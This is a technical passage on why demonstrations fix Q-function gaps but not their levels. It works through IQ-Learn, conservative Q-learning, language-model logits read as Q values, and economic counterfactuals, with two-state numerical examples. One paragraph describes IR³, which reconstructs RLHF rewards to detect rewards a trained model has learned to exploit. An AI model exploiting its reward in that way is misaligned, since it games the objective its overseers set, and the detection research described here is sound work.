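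Kim and colleagues study the harder case in which no demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on how much return they lose, and each limit is a linear constraint on the reward. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but cannot enlarge it.

They give a condition under which the set of feasible rewards must shrink, for rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the existing demonstrators have visited 50 state–action pairs, and a new demonstrator spends 10% of the time on other pairs. With a reward of 1/50 on each visited pair and zero elsewhere, all the existing demonstrators are optimal, but the new one loses 0.1/50 = 0.002 per period. If the new demonstrator's declared limit on this loss is below 0.002, that reward is no longer feasible.

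If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Kim and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrators' constraints exclude every reward under which the optimal policy does badly.

Neither result narrows the set to a single point. A constant reward satisfies any list of upper limits. Excluding it requires a lower limit, such as knowing that the novice loses at least 1. In the example, this lower limit would also limit the reward for staying to at most 0.8 and narrow Q(A,stay) to between 8.8 and 8.9.

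## What Q-learning methods return when the values are not identified

Limits on how well two demonstrators perform can narrow Q(A,stay) to a range, but a trained network returns a single number even when the data don't determine it. In GLADIUS and GenPQR, an anchor sets the levels of the Q values, while in AIRL the assumed form of the reward sets them. Both are disputable claims about the expert. In other widely used methods, the number depends on a margin, a penalty or the random initialization.

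### A margin instead of a gap

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) addresses an easier problem than inverse reinforcement learning, because its data include rewards. Hester and colleagues trained an agent on recordings of people playing Atari games, then let it practise. In the two-state example, such recordings would show an expert who gets 0 for moving out of A and 1 for each period in B. If those choices are optimal, V(B) = 10 and V(A) = 9. But the recordings would not show the expert staying in A or leaving B, and Hester and colleagues note that such actions "have no data to ground them to realistic values".

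These missing values can make the other estimates wrong. Q-learning repeatedly moves Q(s,a) towards the observed reward plus γ times the largest Q value in the next state. If an untrained network starts with Q(B,move) = 20, the target for moving out of A is 18 and the target for staying in B is 1 + 18 = 19, so leaving B has a higher estimated value than staying.

To prevent this, Hester and colleagues add a large-margin loss for each demonstrated state:

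max [ Q(s,a) + m(a) ] − Q(s,a_E)

The maximum is over all actions, a_E is the action the expert took, and the margin m(a) is zero for a_E and positive for every other action. The loss is zero when the value of every other action is at least its margin below the value of a_E. With a margin of 0.5, the loss in A is zero for any Q(A,stay) of 8.5 or less, which includes the true value of 8.1 but also −100. This margin would rule out a true value of 8.9, as a minimum slack of 0.5 did earlier, and a margin of 1 would also rule out 8.1. The margin therefore sets a minimum gap that may be larger or smaller than the real one.

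The margin loss lowers Q(A,stay) to 8.5 if it starts above that value and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Hester and colleagues also penalise large network weights. In a table with one weight per entry, that penalty would slowly pull Q(A,stay) towards zero and produce a gap of about 9, ten times the true one.

This hardly matters for their purpose, because their agent observes the missing rewards when it practices. Over the first million steps, it scored better than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games. However, they keep the margin loss on the demonstrated states during practice, so it still pushes apart the values of actions whose true gap is smaller than the margin. A researcher who has only demonstrations can't correct the values through practice.

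### The objective of IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, needs no recorded rewards. It searches for the Q function that maximises

E_E[ r_Q(s,a) ] − (1 − γ) V(s₀) − E_E[ ψ(r_Q(s,a)) ].

Here r_Q is the implied reward of the candidate Q function, and s₀ is the starting state. E_E averages over the expert's visits, weighting a visit t periods after the start by (1 − γ)γᵗ. The first term is large when the expert's choices have high rewards. The second subtracts the best soft value available from the start, so a candidate can't score well by making every reward high. The third is a penalty on rewards, such as ψ(r) = r²/4.

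The first two terms turn out to contain only the choice probabilities. Along any trajectory, the sum

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + …

collapses to V(s₀), because each later value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Averaging over the expert's trajectories gives (1 − γ)V(s₀) = E_E[V(s) − γV(s')]. Substituting this and the definition of r_Q into the first two terms, we get

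E_E[ Q(s,a) − γV(s') − V(s) + γV(s') ] = E_E[ Q(s,a) − V(s) ] = E_E[ log π_Q(a|s) ],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q. This is the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Adding any function c(s) to the Q values leaves it unchanged, so, as Kang points out, only the penalty can select the levels.

In the next table, we check this for the expert who moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and demonstrations that start in A. All four Q functions fit the frequencies exactly.

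| Q function | V(A) | V(B) | Average reward | First two terms | Average squared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | 0 | 0 | −0.362 | −0.362 | 0.54 |
| Staying pays 0 | 16.09 | 1.05 | 1.248 | −0.362 | 56.8 |
| Moving pays 0 | 12.08 | 13.18 | 0.846 | −0.362 | 1.05 |
| Smallest squared reward | 3.62 | 4.32 | 0 | −0.362 | 0.30 |

When no interaction with the environment is possible, Garg and colleagues make the same substitution in the algorithm itself, which then maximises the log-likelihood minus the penalty. The discount factor appears only in the penalty. They tested this version with one demonstration on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and training was stable with a discount factor of 0.99 but unstable with zero. The stability gained from the higher discount factor must therefore have come through the penalty.

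### What the reward penalty selects

The last row of the table is the Q function that IQ-Learn approaches as the weight on a squared penalty shrinks towards zero. Its values V(A) and V(B) minimise the average squared reward over the expert's discounted visits, where each reward is log π(a|s) + V(s) − 0.9 V(s'). Of these visits, 20.9% are to A and 79.1% are to B. The minimum is at V(A) ≈ 3.62 and V(B) ≈ 4.32, which gives rewards of −1.25 for staying in A, −0.50 for leaving A, 0.33 for staying in B and −1.24 for leaving B.

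The demonstrations don't determine any of these levels. When the average squared reward is minimized, the expert's average reward must be zero, because otherwise adding a constant to every reward would make the average square smaller. V(A) is then the expert's discounted entropy, 0.362/0.1. Two people who make the same choices therefore get the same average reward of zero, even if one loves the job and the other can barely stand it.

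The returned values also depend on where the recordings begin. If the same expert starts in B, the minimum moves to V(A) ≈ 2.33 and V(B) ≈ 3.42, because the penalty now gives even more weight to rewards in B. The difference between the two state values rises from 0.70 to 1.09, although the choice probabilities are the same.

In practice, training may stop before it reaches the minimum. When the discount factor is close to 1, even a large common shift in the Q values barely changes the rewards, so the penalty does little to correct it. For problems with a known reward, Rawat and Rust describe a related method that avoids this difficulty by subtracting the Bellman error in a reference state from the errors elsewhere. This removes the common level from the fit, which then depends mainly on differences between states.

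At its usual strength the penalty changes the gaps too. With ψ(r) = r²/4, the best Q function in the example moves out of A only 75.8% of the time and stays in B 84.2% of the time. The gaps shrink from 1.386 to 1.14 and from 2.197 to 1.67. Garg and colleagues derive the condition behind this. At the optimum, each reward equals

2 × (1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)),

where ρ and ρ_E are the discounted frequencies with which the fitted policy and the expert visit that pair. Staying in A gets −1.04 because the fitted policy does it 1.52 times as often as the expert. The reward measures how far the imitation is off, and a perfect imitation would have rewards of zero everywhere. But an agent with no rewards would choose at random, so the fitted policy ends up somewhere between the expert's and a random one.

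Different penalties lead to different solutions, as Garg and colleagues point out. They also consider a penalty that is zero as long as every reward stays within a fixed range. If the range is from −3 to 3, three of the four Q functions in the table tie for the best score, and which one the algorithm returns depends on where it started.

IQ-Learn imitates experts very well. Trained on a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with the expert's 5,313. Garg and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones and found correlations ranging from 0.67 on the Atari game Pong to 0.99 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The Hopper figure compares total rewards for whole episodes, in which most of any potential shaping cancels, so a Q function with badly wrong levels could produce an equally high correlation. They list as a limitation that the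 recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments.

### Conservative penalties

Garg and colleagues notice that offline IQ-Learn with a squared penalty has the same objective as conservative Q-learning with every reward set to zero. Conservative Q-learning was designed for fixed datasets that do record rewards. It fits the Bellman equation and adds a penalty, which in its most common form is the average of

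log Σ exp(Q(s,a')) − Q(s,a)

over the states and actions in the data. The penalty lowers the values of actions that the data rarely contain. It is also the negative log-likelihood of a softmax expert, so it ignores every shift c(s) and sets no lower limit on the value of an action missing from the data. Observed rewards hold the levels in place. Without them, a researcher has to find out what does.

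*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) applies conservative Q-learning to demonstrations without rewards by alternating between two steps. The first fits a Q function to the current reward with the conservative penalty, and the second updates the reward. Park wanted to choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, but the likelihood doesn't depend on the reward when the Q function is held fixed. The second step therefore fits the reward to the one implied by the current Q function.

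This leaves the levels where they started. When all the data come from the expert and the reward can take any value for each state and action, the Bellman equation holds exactly for the current Q function once the reward equals the implied reward. After that, only the conservative penalty can change the Q function, and the penalty does not depend on the levels. If each step runs to completion, the average Q value in a state, weighted by the expert's choice probabilities, stays the same after the first round. In the two-state example, starting with all rewards and Q values at zero leads to V(A) = 1.12 and V(B) = 0.95. If the reward instead starts at 1 for both choices in B, V(B) ends at 1.95. The two runs fit the expert equally well but rank the two states in opposite orders.

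Park presents theoretical guarantees for the method, including convergence to a unique reward, but one of the assumptions is identifiability, meaning that the demonstrations are informative enough to determine the reward parameters uniquely "(up to symmetry)". The convergence proof also assumes that each round of the algorithm brings any two candidate rewards closer together, which would allow only one fixed point. That can't be true for a fully flexible reward, because each of the four Q functions in the earlier table is a fixed point. The assumptions could hold for a reward with few enough parameters, but a researcher would have to show that separately.

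A second theorem in the paper states that the expert earns the highest possible return under the learned reward. Its proof gives the expert's observed action a probability of one, which contradicts the paper's assumption of a softmax expert who sometimes takes worse actions. In experiments on four simulated robots, which measured returns but not the accuracy of the Q values, agents trained on the learned rewards mostly matched or beat those from three earlier imitation methods.

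Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, use a different form of caution. They first train several models of the environment and measure how uncertain the predictions are for each state and action. They then add a penalty U(s,a), which is more negative where the uncertainty is greater, to the reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

The expert's choices depend only on the sum of the reward r and the penalty U. If a flexible reward is fitted to an action that the expert takes, a penalty of −1 raises the inferred reward by 1 and leaves the Q value unchanged. Anyone who later uses that reward without the penalty will overvalue the actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

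For an action the expert never takes, the likelihood is highest when the reward is the lowest the model allows, and the penalty lowers the Q value further. Kang considers this useful because it discourages a learner from entering states the data don't cover. But the action's Q value depends on the limit on rewards and the size of the penalty.

Zeng and colleagues prove that with enough transition data, their reward explains the expert's actions almost as well as the best reward their model can express. The theorem bounds the difference in log-likelihood, which potential shaping doesn't affect, so it doesn't bound the distance to the expert's true reward. The theorem requires transition data only for the states and actions the expert visits, which is enough to explain the expert's choices but not to value the alternatives.

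### Language-model logits as Q values

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax of the logits gives the probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret the logits as soft Q values in *From r to Q∗*. The state is the text so far, called the prefix, and the action is the next token. Each token leads to exactly one new prefix. The discount factor is 1, which is not a problem because every text ends.

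Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q function for some reward. This is an instance of the implied-reward result, which holds for any table of numbers, including the logits of an untrained model. They also point out that the next-token probabilities determine the logits after each prefix only up to an additive constant.

The usual training objective, next-token likelihood, doesn't determine the common level of the logits after a prefix. Its gradients with respect to those logits sum to zero, so a gradient step on the logits themselves would leave their average unchanged. The level can still change during training because all prefixes share the same network weights, and it depends on the initial weights and any penalty on large weights. A language model has one such free level for every possible prefix, compared with two in the two-state example.

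Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer log-probabilities of −0.1, −2.3 and −0.1, and the third token ends the text. The implied reward of a token is its log-probability plus the level before it minus the level after it, where the level is V(s) and is zero once the text has ended. Three sets of levels give three different accounts of the same answer:

| Levels before each token | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
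|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| 0, −0.1, −2.4 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 12, 9, 14 | 2.9 | −7.3 | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The first row treats log-probabilities as rewards. The second assumes only the finished answer earns a reward, as in much of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate whole answers. The third uses arbitrary levels, like those raw logits may have, which make the last token look like the best part of the answer.

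The only level that affects a complete answer's total reward is the one at the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. The difference in total reward between two such answers is therefore identified and equals the difference in their log-probabilities, so searching for the answer with the highest total doesn't require the levels. Rafailov and colleagues tested such a search on a model that summarises Reddit posts. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, but keeping many more made the summaries very long and lowered their quality.

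They trained their own model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. They scored each token by β log(π/π_ref), where π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly the training discourages departures from π_ref. In one example, they changed a salary in a correct summary from $38,000 to $250,000, and the score singled out the incorrect tokens. The score is useful for finding mistakes, but it is an advantage, which equals the token's reward plus the change in level. It therefore can't show whether people dislike the wrong salary itself or the finished summary that contains it. The first two rows of the table can't be told apart for the same reason.

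### Extracting rewards from logits

Later papers extract a reward from the logits without any preference data. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a 2025 result that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward. This "endogenous reward" is the implied reward of the logits. The proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts and that each token leads to a known next prefix. Neither assumption fixes the levels of the logits, so two models that write exactly the same text can have different endogenous rewards.

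*LC-ERD* (2026) gives a similar proof and concludes that the recovered reward characterises the logical consistency of the training data. The equivalence between logits and Q values can't support that conclusion, because it would also hold for a model trained on nonsense. Whether the reward reflects logical consistency has to be tested empirically, and a token-by-token test also requires a justification for the levels of the Q values.

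Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is the same as IQ-Learn with a discount factor of 1 and no reward penalty, because IQ-Learn's first two terms collapse into the log-likelihood. Fine-tuning therefore lacks the penalty, which is the only part of IQ-Learn that selects levels. Li and colleagues accept this and use log-probabilities instead of raw logits as a shaped version of the reward. In log-probabilities, all the levels are zero.

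Log-probabilities are never positive, so maximising their sum favours short answers. To correct this, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. The resulting reward is no longer a shaped version of the original one, because the subtraction also changes the gaps between tokens' rewards. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its probability for the better one rises from 70% at the checkpoint to 80% at the end of fine-tuning. The subtraction reduces the gap from 1.386 to 0.539. If the probability had already reached 80% at the checkpoint, the gap would be zero. The reward therefore measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, and a different checkpoint would give a different reward.

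They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The theorem requires a strongly convex reward penalty, such as a squared one, but their equivalence with fine-tuning omits this penalty. In the proof, the ideal policy matches the expert exactly, so the slope of the penalty is zero at the ideal reward. With a squared penalty, this means the ideal reward is zero for every token, whoever the expert is.

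Further training on this reward still improved four fine-tuned models of four to eight billion parameters on instruction-following tests. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct factor of 1.2 with 2.2 in a worked answer, the wrong digit received a low reward.

*IR³* (2026) scores whole answers, which leaves one free level per prompt instead of one per prefix. It tries to reconstruct what reinforcement learning from human feedback rewarded in a model, to detect rewards that the model has learned to exploit. A separate network receives one answer from the trained model and several from the model before training, all to the same prompt, and learns a reward that picks out the trained model's answer. With enough data, the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt equals the difference in how much training changed their log-probabilities. Adding a constant to the rewards of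 all answers to one prompt doesn't affect the comparison, so the scores can rank answers to the same prompt but can't show that the model did better on one prompt than on another. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

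## Testing a recovered Q function and deciding what it can be used for

Measuring how well a recovered Q function fits held-out demonstrations can't detect a wrong level. Suppose an expert moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time. Three candidates are log π, the Q function that assumes staying has zero reward, and the Q function that assumes moving has zero reward. Their values of V(B) − V(A) are 0, −15.04 and 1.09, respectively. On new data with equally many visits to A and B, all three have an expected log-likelihood of −0.413 per choice, because they give the same choice probabilities.

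Held-out data do test the gaps, but for an action that never appears they again give only a lower bound.

Two other common tests have the same weakness. The Bellman error is zero for any Q function paired with its implied reward. A softmax agent trained in the original environment on any of the three implied rewards learns to leave A 80% of the time and stay in B 90% of the time, so its return matches the expert's.

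### Finding out what sets the values

A more useful check is to change the fitted values and see which terms of the training objective change. For example, suppose the fitted values are log π, the demonstrations start in A, and the objective is that of IQ-Learn with a squared reward penalty. Adding 5 to both values in B leaves the log-likelihood at −0.362 but raises the average squared reward from 0.54 to 4.5, so the original values score better only because of the penalty. If no term changes, the level of the values comes from the initial weights or from when training stopped. The same check works for an undemonstrated action, by lowering its value by 10 and seeing whether anything other than a penalty or a margin changes.

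Researchers can also refit the model with other penalties, anchors and random seeds, and compare the values of undemonstrated actions. If the runs fit the demonstrations equally well but disagree on these values, the data don't determine them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks that start near zero and share a weight penalty may agree for that reason alone. Some runs should therefore start from deliberately shifted values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the fitted policy can stay the same when the anchor changes, so trying another anchor only requires solving the anchor equation again.

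When the fits disagree, reporting the range is better than picking one. If we assume only that all four rewards lie between −2 and 2, the values of V(B) − V(A) that fit the expert's frequencies run from −1.01 to 3.20. This range excludes the −15.04 from the staying anchor but doesn't settle which state is better. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops this approach in general. It derives the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions allow, including bounds on a policy's average welfare effect, and adds methods to account for sampling error.

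### Simulations and outside evidence

Simulation allows the recovered Q function to be compared with a known one. The researcher chooses a reward, solves for its Q function, generates demonstrations with about the same coverage as the real ones, and compares the recovered gaps and levels with the true ones separately. A second simulation should violate the anchor assumption, since the tests of GLADIUS and GenPQR did not do this.

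Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ran a simulation of this kind. Their firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. Entering costs 9, each further period has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in 10 from selling the equipment. They then recovered the rewards from the firm's exact choice probabilities under two false assumptions that researchers often make:

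| Assumption | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Scrap value is zero | −0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed cost is zero | 113.5 | 0 | 120 |

Both wrong models reproduce the firm's choices exactly. In the first, the firm gets paid for entering.

Sometimes a market price provides direct evidence about levels. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues also studied US field owners who choose each year between crops and other uses, such as pasture. An earlier model had set the fixed part of the reward for not planting crops to zero. They estimated that fixed part by treating a field's resale price as its state value, and rejected the hypothesis that it was zero. For a field that had just grown crops, the estimate was about −$2,380 per acre. The test depends on a field's price equaling its value to the owner.

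### What each use requires

A Q function with the wrong levels can still be good enough for some purposes. The next table assumes a softmax expert, a known discount factor and known transition probabilities.

| Use | What must be right | Do the choices determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | Choice probabilities | Yes, in visited states |
| Ranking the actions in a state | Signs of the gaps | Yes, in visited states |
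| Pricing a mistake in dollars | Gaps and temperature | Only with a known temperature |
| Comparing policies from the same start | Gaps wherever the policies go | Yes, with enough coverage |
| Comparing starting states | Differences between levels | No |
| Predicting choices after transitions change | Usually differences between levels | Usually not |
| Stating the total value of a policy | Every level | No |

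With an optimal expert, the choices are enough for imitation, but not to rank the remaining actions or to compare two arbitrary policies.

Two policies can be compared even though their long-run rewards are not identified. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any reward in the shaping class gives the correct difference between the two policies' long-run rewards. The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory, as the state values did in IQ-Learn's objective, except for the term at the starting state. That term changes the long-run reward of every policy that starts there by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference.

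In the example, we can compare always moving with always staying, starting from A:

| Reward | Always move | Always stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π | −12.081 | −16.094 | 4.013 |
| Staying pays 0 | 4.013 | 0 | 4.013 |
| Moving pays 0 | 0 | −4.013 | 4.013 |

A researcher who wants only this difference can therefore use log π as the reward without an anchor. Like the gaps, the difference is in units of the temperature.

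The rewards no longer agree when we compare two starting states. Staying in B forever is worth 15.04 more than staying in A forever if the reward is log π, 16.13 more if moving has reward 0, and the same if staying has reward 0.

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, states the general rule that a model can determine a quantity only if it is the same for every equivalent set of parameters. Gao warns especially about percentages, because an arbitrary zero point changes the denominator. In the table above, switching from staying to moving removes a quarter of the loss under log π and all of it if moving is assigned 0. The percentage is undefined if staying is assigned 0.

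### Predicting choices after a change

Economists often estimate rewards to predict how people will react to something new. For example, Rawat and Rust describe how other researchers used a model of the Danish car market to predict the effects of lower taxes on new cars. Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, so past data contained little direct evidence about lower taxes.

Whether such a prediction is possible depends on what changes. The next table shows how often each candidate Q function predicts that the expert in our example will choose to move in A:

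| Change | log π | Staying pays 0 | Moving pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Extra reward of 1 for moving out of A | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Leaving B becomes impossible | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reward for moving out of A rises by 10% | 79.9% | 85.3% | 80% |
| Moving from A now leads back to A | 80% | almost 100% | 59.9% |

The last row covers the jammed door again, where only the immediate rewards in A matter, and these differ between the three candidates. In the row above it, 10% of an unknown reward could be positive, negative or zero.

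Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found the exact condition that separates the two kinds of change. They leave the rewards of one action free and write every other reward in terms of them. With staying as the free action, the choice frequencies give

r(A,move) = 14.92 + 10 r(A,stay) − 9 r(B,stay).

A prediction is identified if it doesn't depend on the free rewards. With the door jammed, the gap in A is

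r(A,move) − r(A,stay) = 14.92 − 9 [r(B,stay) − r(A,stay)],

so the prediction depends on how much better it is to stay in B than in A. It is also very sensitive. If the difference is 1.5, the expert chooses to move 81% of the time, and if it is 1.7, only 41%. Assuming that all rewards lie between −2 and 2 narrows the prediction only to between 18% and 91%.

Their condition gives the following results for softmax experts and for other known shock distributions:

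- **Adding known amounts to rewards** always gives an identified prediction. So does multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
- **Changing only some rewards by a percentage** generally does not, because the change depends on the unknown rewards.
- **Removing an action** does, as long as the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same.
- **Giving one group the rewards of another** does if the groups face the same transition law and all the rewards change. Replacing the rewards of only one action does not.
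- **Changing the transition law** does only if the matrix (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ stays the same for every action a, where P_a contains the transition probabilities of a, and J is the free action. In the example, jamming the door changes the row of this matrix for A from (10, −9) to (1, 0).

The last condition is less restrictive when we know more about the reward. Suppose we know how a firm's profits depend on market demand, but not its entry and exit costs. If the firm's choices don't affect demand, we can still predict how it would respond to more volatile demand, because the change affects only the known part of the reward.

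Prediction is harder when decision makers interact. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that in games between firms, the effect of even adding a known amount to payoffs may not be identified. Each firm's rivals are part of its environment, so when they react to the change, the firm's transition law changes too.

### A subsidy and a fertiliser tax

The simulated firm shows how large the errors can be. When demand is low, a firm outside the market enters 73.0% of the time. The government can reduce the true entry cost from 9 to 8.1 either by paying 0.9 or by covering 10% of the cost. The true model and both wrong ones predict that the fixed payment raises entry to 80.3%.

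For the 10% subsidy, the true answer is still 80.3%, but the model with zero scrap value predicts a fall to 72.5% because its entry cost is negative, which turns the subsidy into a tax. The model with zero fixed cost predicts 99.8%, and a gain in the firm's value of 89.8 instead of 5.5.

The farmland study found the same pattern in real data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues compared a model that sets the fixed part of the reward for not planting to zero with one that uses land prices. Both gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by roughly 5.7%. This prediction doesn't depend on the anchor because crop returns belong to the measured part of the reward.

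They then simulated something like a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field unplanted for a year can restore its soil and reduce the need for fertiliser, so they raised the cost of replanting by 10% of the estimated benefit of leaving it unplanted. The model based on land prices predicted a 16% fall in cropland. The other model predicted a 32% rise, because it had estimated that a year unplanted makes planting more expensive, which turned the intended tax into a subsidy.

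### Behaviour and welfare

A Q function can predict the expert's behaviour correctly and still give the wrong change in the expert's welfare. If all four rewards in the two-state example double, every candidate Q function predicts that the expert will move out of A 95% of the time. But V(A) falls by 2.2 if the candidate is log π, rises by 13.9 if staying has reward 0, and rises by 9.9 if moving has reward 0. Doubling the rewards also doubles the unknown shift c(s), so the shift doesn't cancel when we subtract the old value from the new one. If we add known amounts to the rewards instead, the shift cancels and the welfare change is identified.

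Gao considers counterfactuals safest when they concern observable quantities, such as choice probabilities. This holds in Gao's static examples, but in a dynamic problem even a predicted choice probability can depend on the anchor, as the jammed door example shows.

### Choosing a change that tests the levels

Observing the expert in a changed environment can test the levels only if the candidates make different predictions there. An extra reward of 1 for moving out of A would be a poor test, because all three candidates predict 83.5%. If the expert's behavior didn't match that prediction, we would have to doubt an assumption the candidates share, such as the softmax rule, the discount factor or the transition law.

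Jamming the door is a better test because no amount of data from the original environment could separate the predictions of 59.9% and 80%. After 25 visits to A with the door jammed, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the predictions are two standard errors apart. After 100 visits, they are four standard errors apart.

A result near 59.9% would support the value of 1.09 for V(B) − V(A), but only if jamming the door leaves the reward for trying to move unchanged. Someone who finds a jammed door frustrating would try it less often, and we would overestimate the value of B. If we use the result to correct the Q function, we need another changed environment to test it independently.

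### Confidence intervals

Even an identified quantity has sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first posted in December 2025, shows how to calculate confidence intervals for differences between policies without assuming an anchor or a formula for the reward. For a policy chosen in advance, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate the expert's choice probabilities and use their logarithms as the reward.
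2. Estimate the Q function of the new policy under this reward, and average its values over the starting states.
3. Correct the average for errors in the estimated choice probabilities and Q function. The correction gives more weight to states and actions that the new policy would reach more often than the expert does.
4. Calculate the standard error from the variation between trajectories.

The third step matters because flexible models, such as neural networks, often smooth their estimates, which can bias the average by more than its standard error. In a simulation with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that adjusts its behaviour after losing access to some actions. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% of repetitions for the fixed policy and 94.3% for the adjusting agent. With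 2,500 trajectories, coverage for the adjusting agent was only 90.0%.

The theory requires the expert to take every action with at least some minimum probability, so it doesn't cover optimal experts or actions missing from the data.

The paper applies the method to 731 episodes of illness among US workers in 1987. Each day, a worker chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The counterfactual rules out doctor's visits in the first three days. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits falls by 0.225 per episode (95% interval 0.198 to 0.251). In a second application, the paper removes sterilisation from the contraceptive choices that Hotz and Miller studied. The estimated change in births is close to zero, mainly because couples switch to temporary contraception.

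In the medical application, the restriction raises the expected discounted reward by an estimated 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455. This doesn't establish that workers are better off, because the measure leaves out the private shocks, or the entropy in the machine-learning version. Some workers have reasons to see a doctor early that aren't recorded in the data, and the restriction stops them from doing so.

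The same effect appears in the two-state example. Making it impossible to leave B raises the expert's expected reward from A by 2.04 but lowers the soft value V(A) by 0.92. Both numbers are the same for all three candidate Q functions, so the choice of anchor doesn't explain the difference in sign. A reported welfare gain is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether welfare includes the shocks.

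The medical results also show that some estimates depend on the discount factor much more than others. When it rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the estimated gain from the restriction changes from 0.383 to 0.409. The estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor on the first day rises from 0.18 to 0.86, with the reward for going to work without seeing one fixed at zero. Each interval assumes that the discount factor is correct, so its width doesn't reflect uncertainty about that factor.
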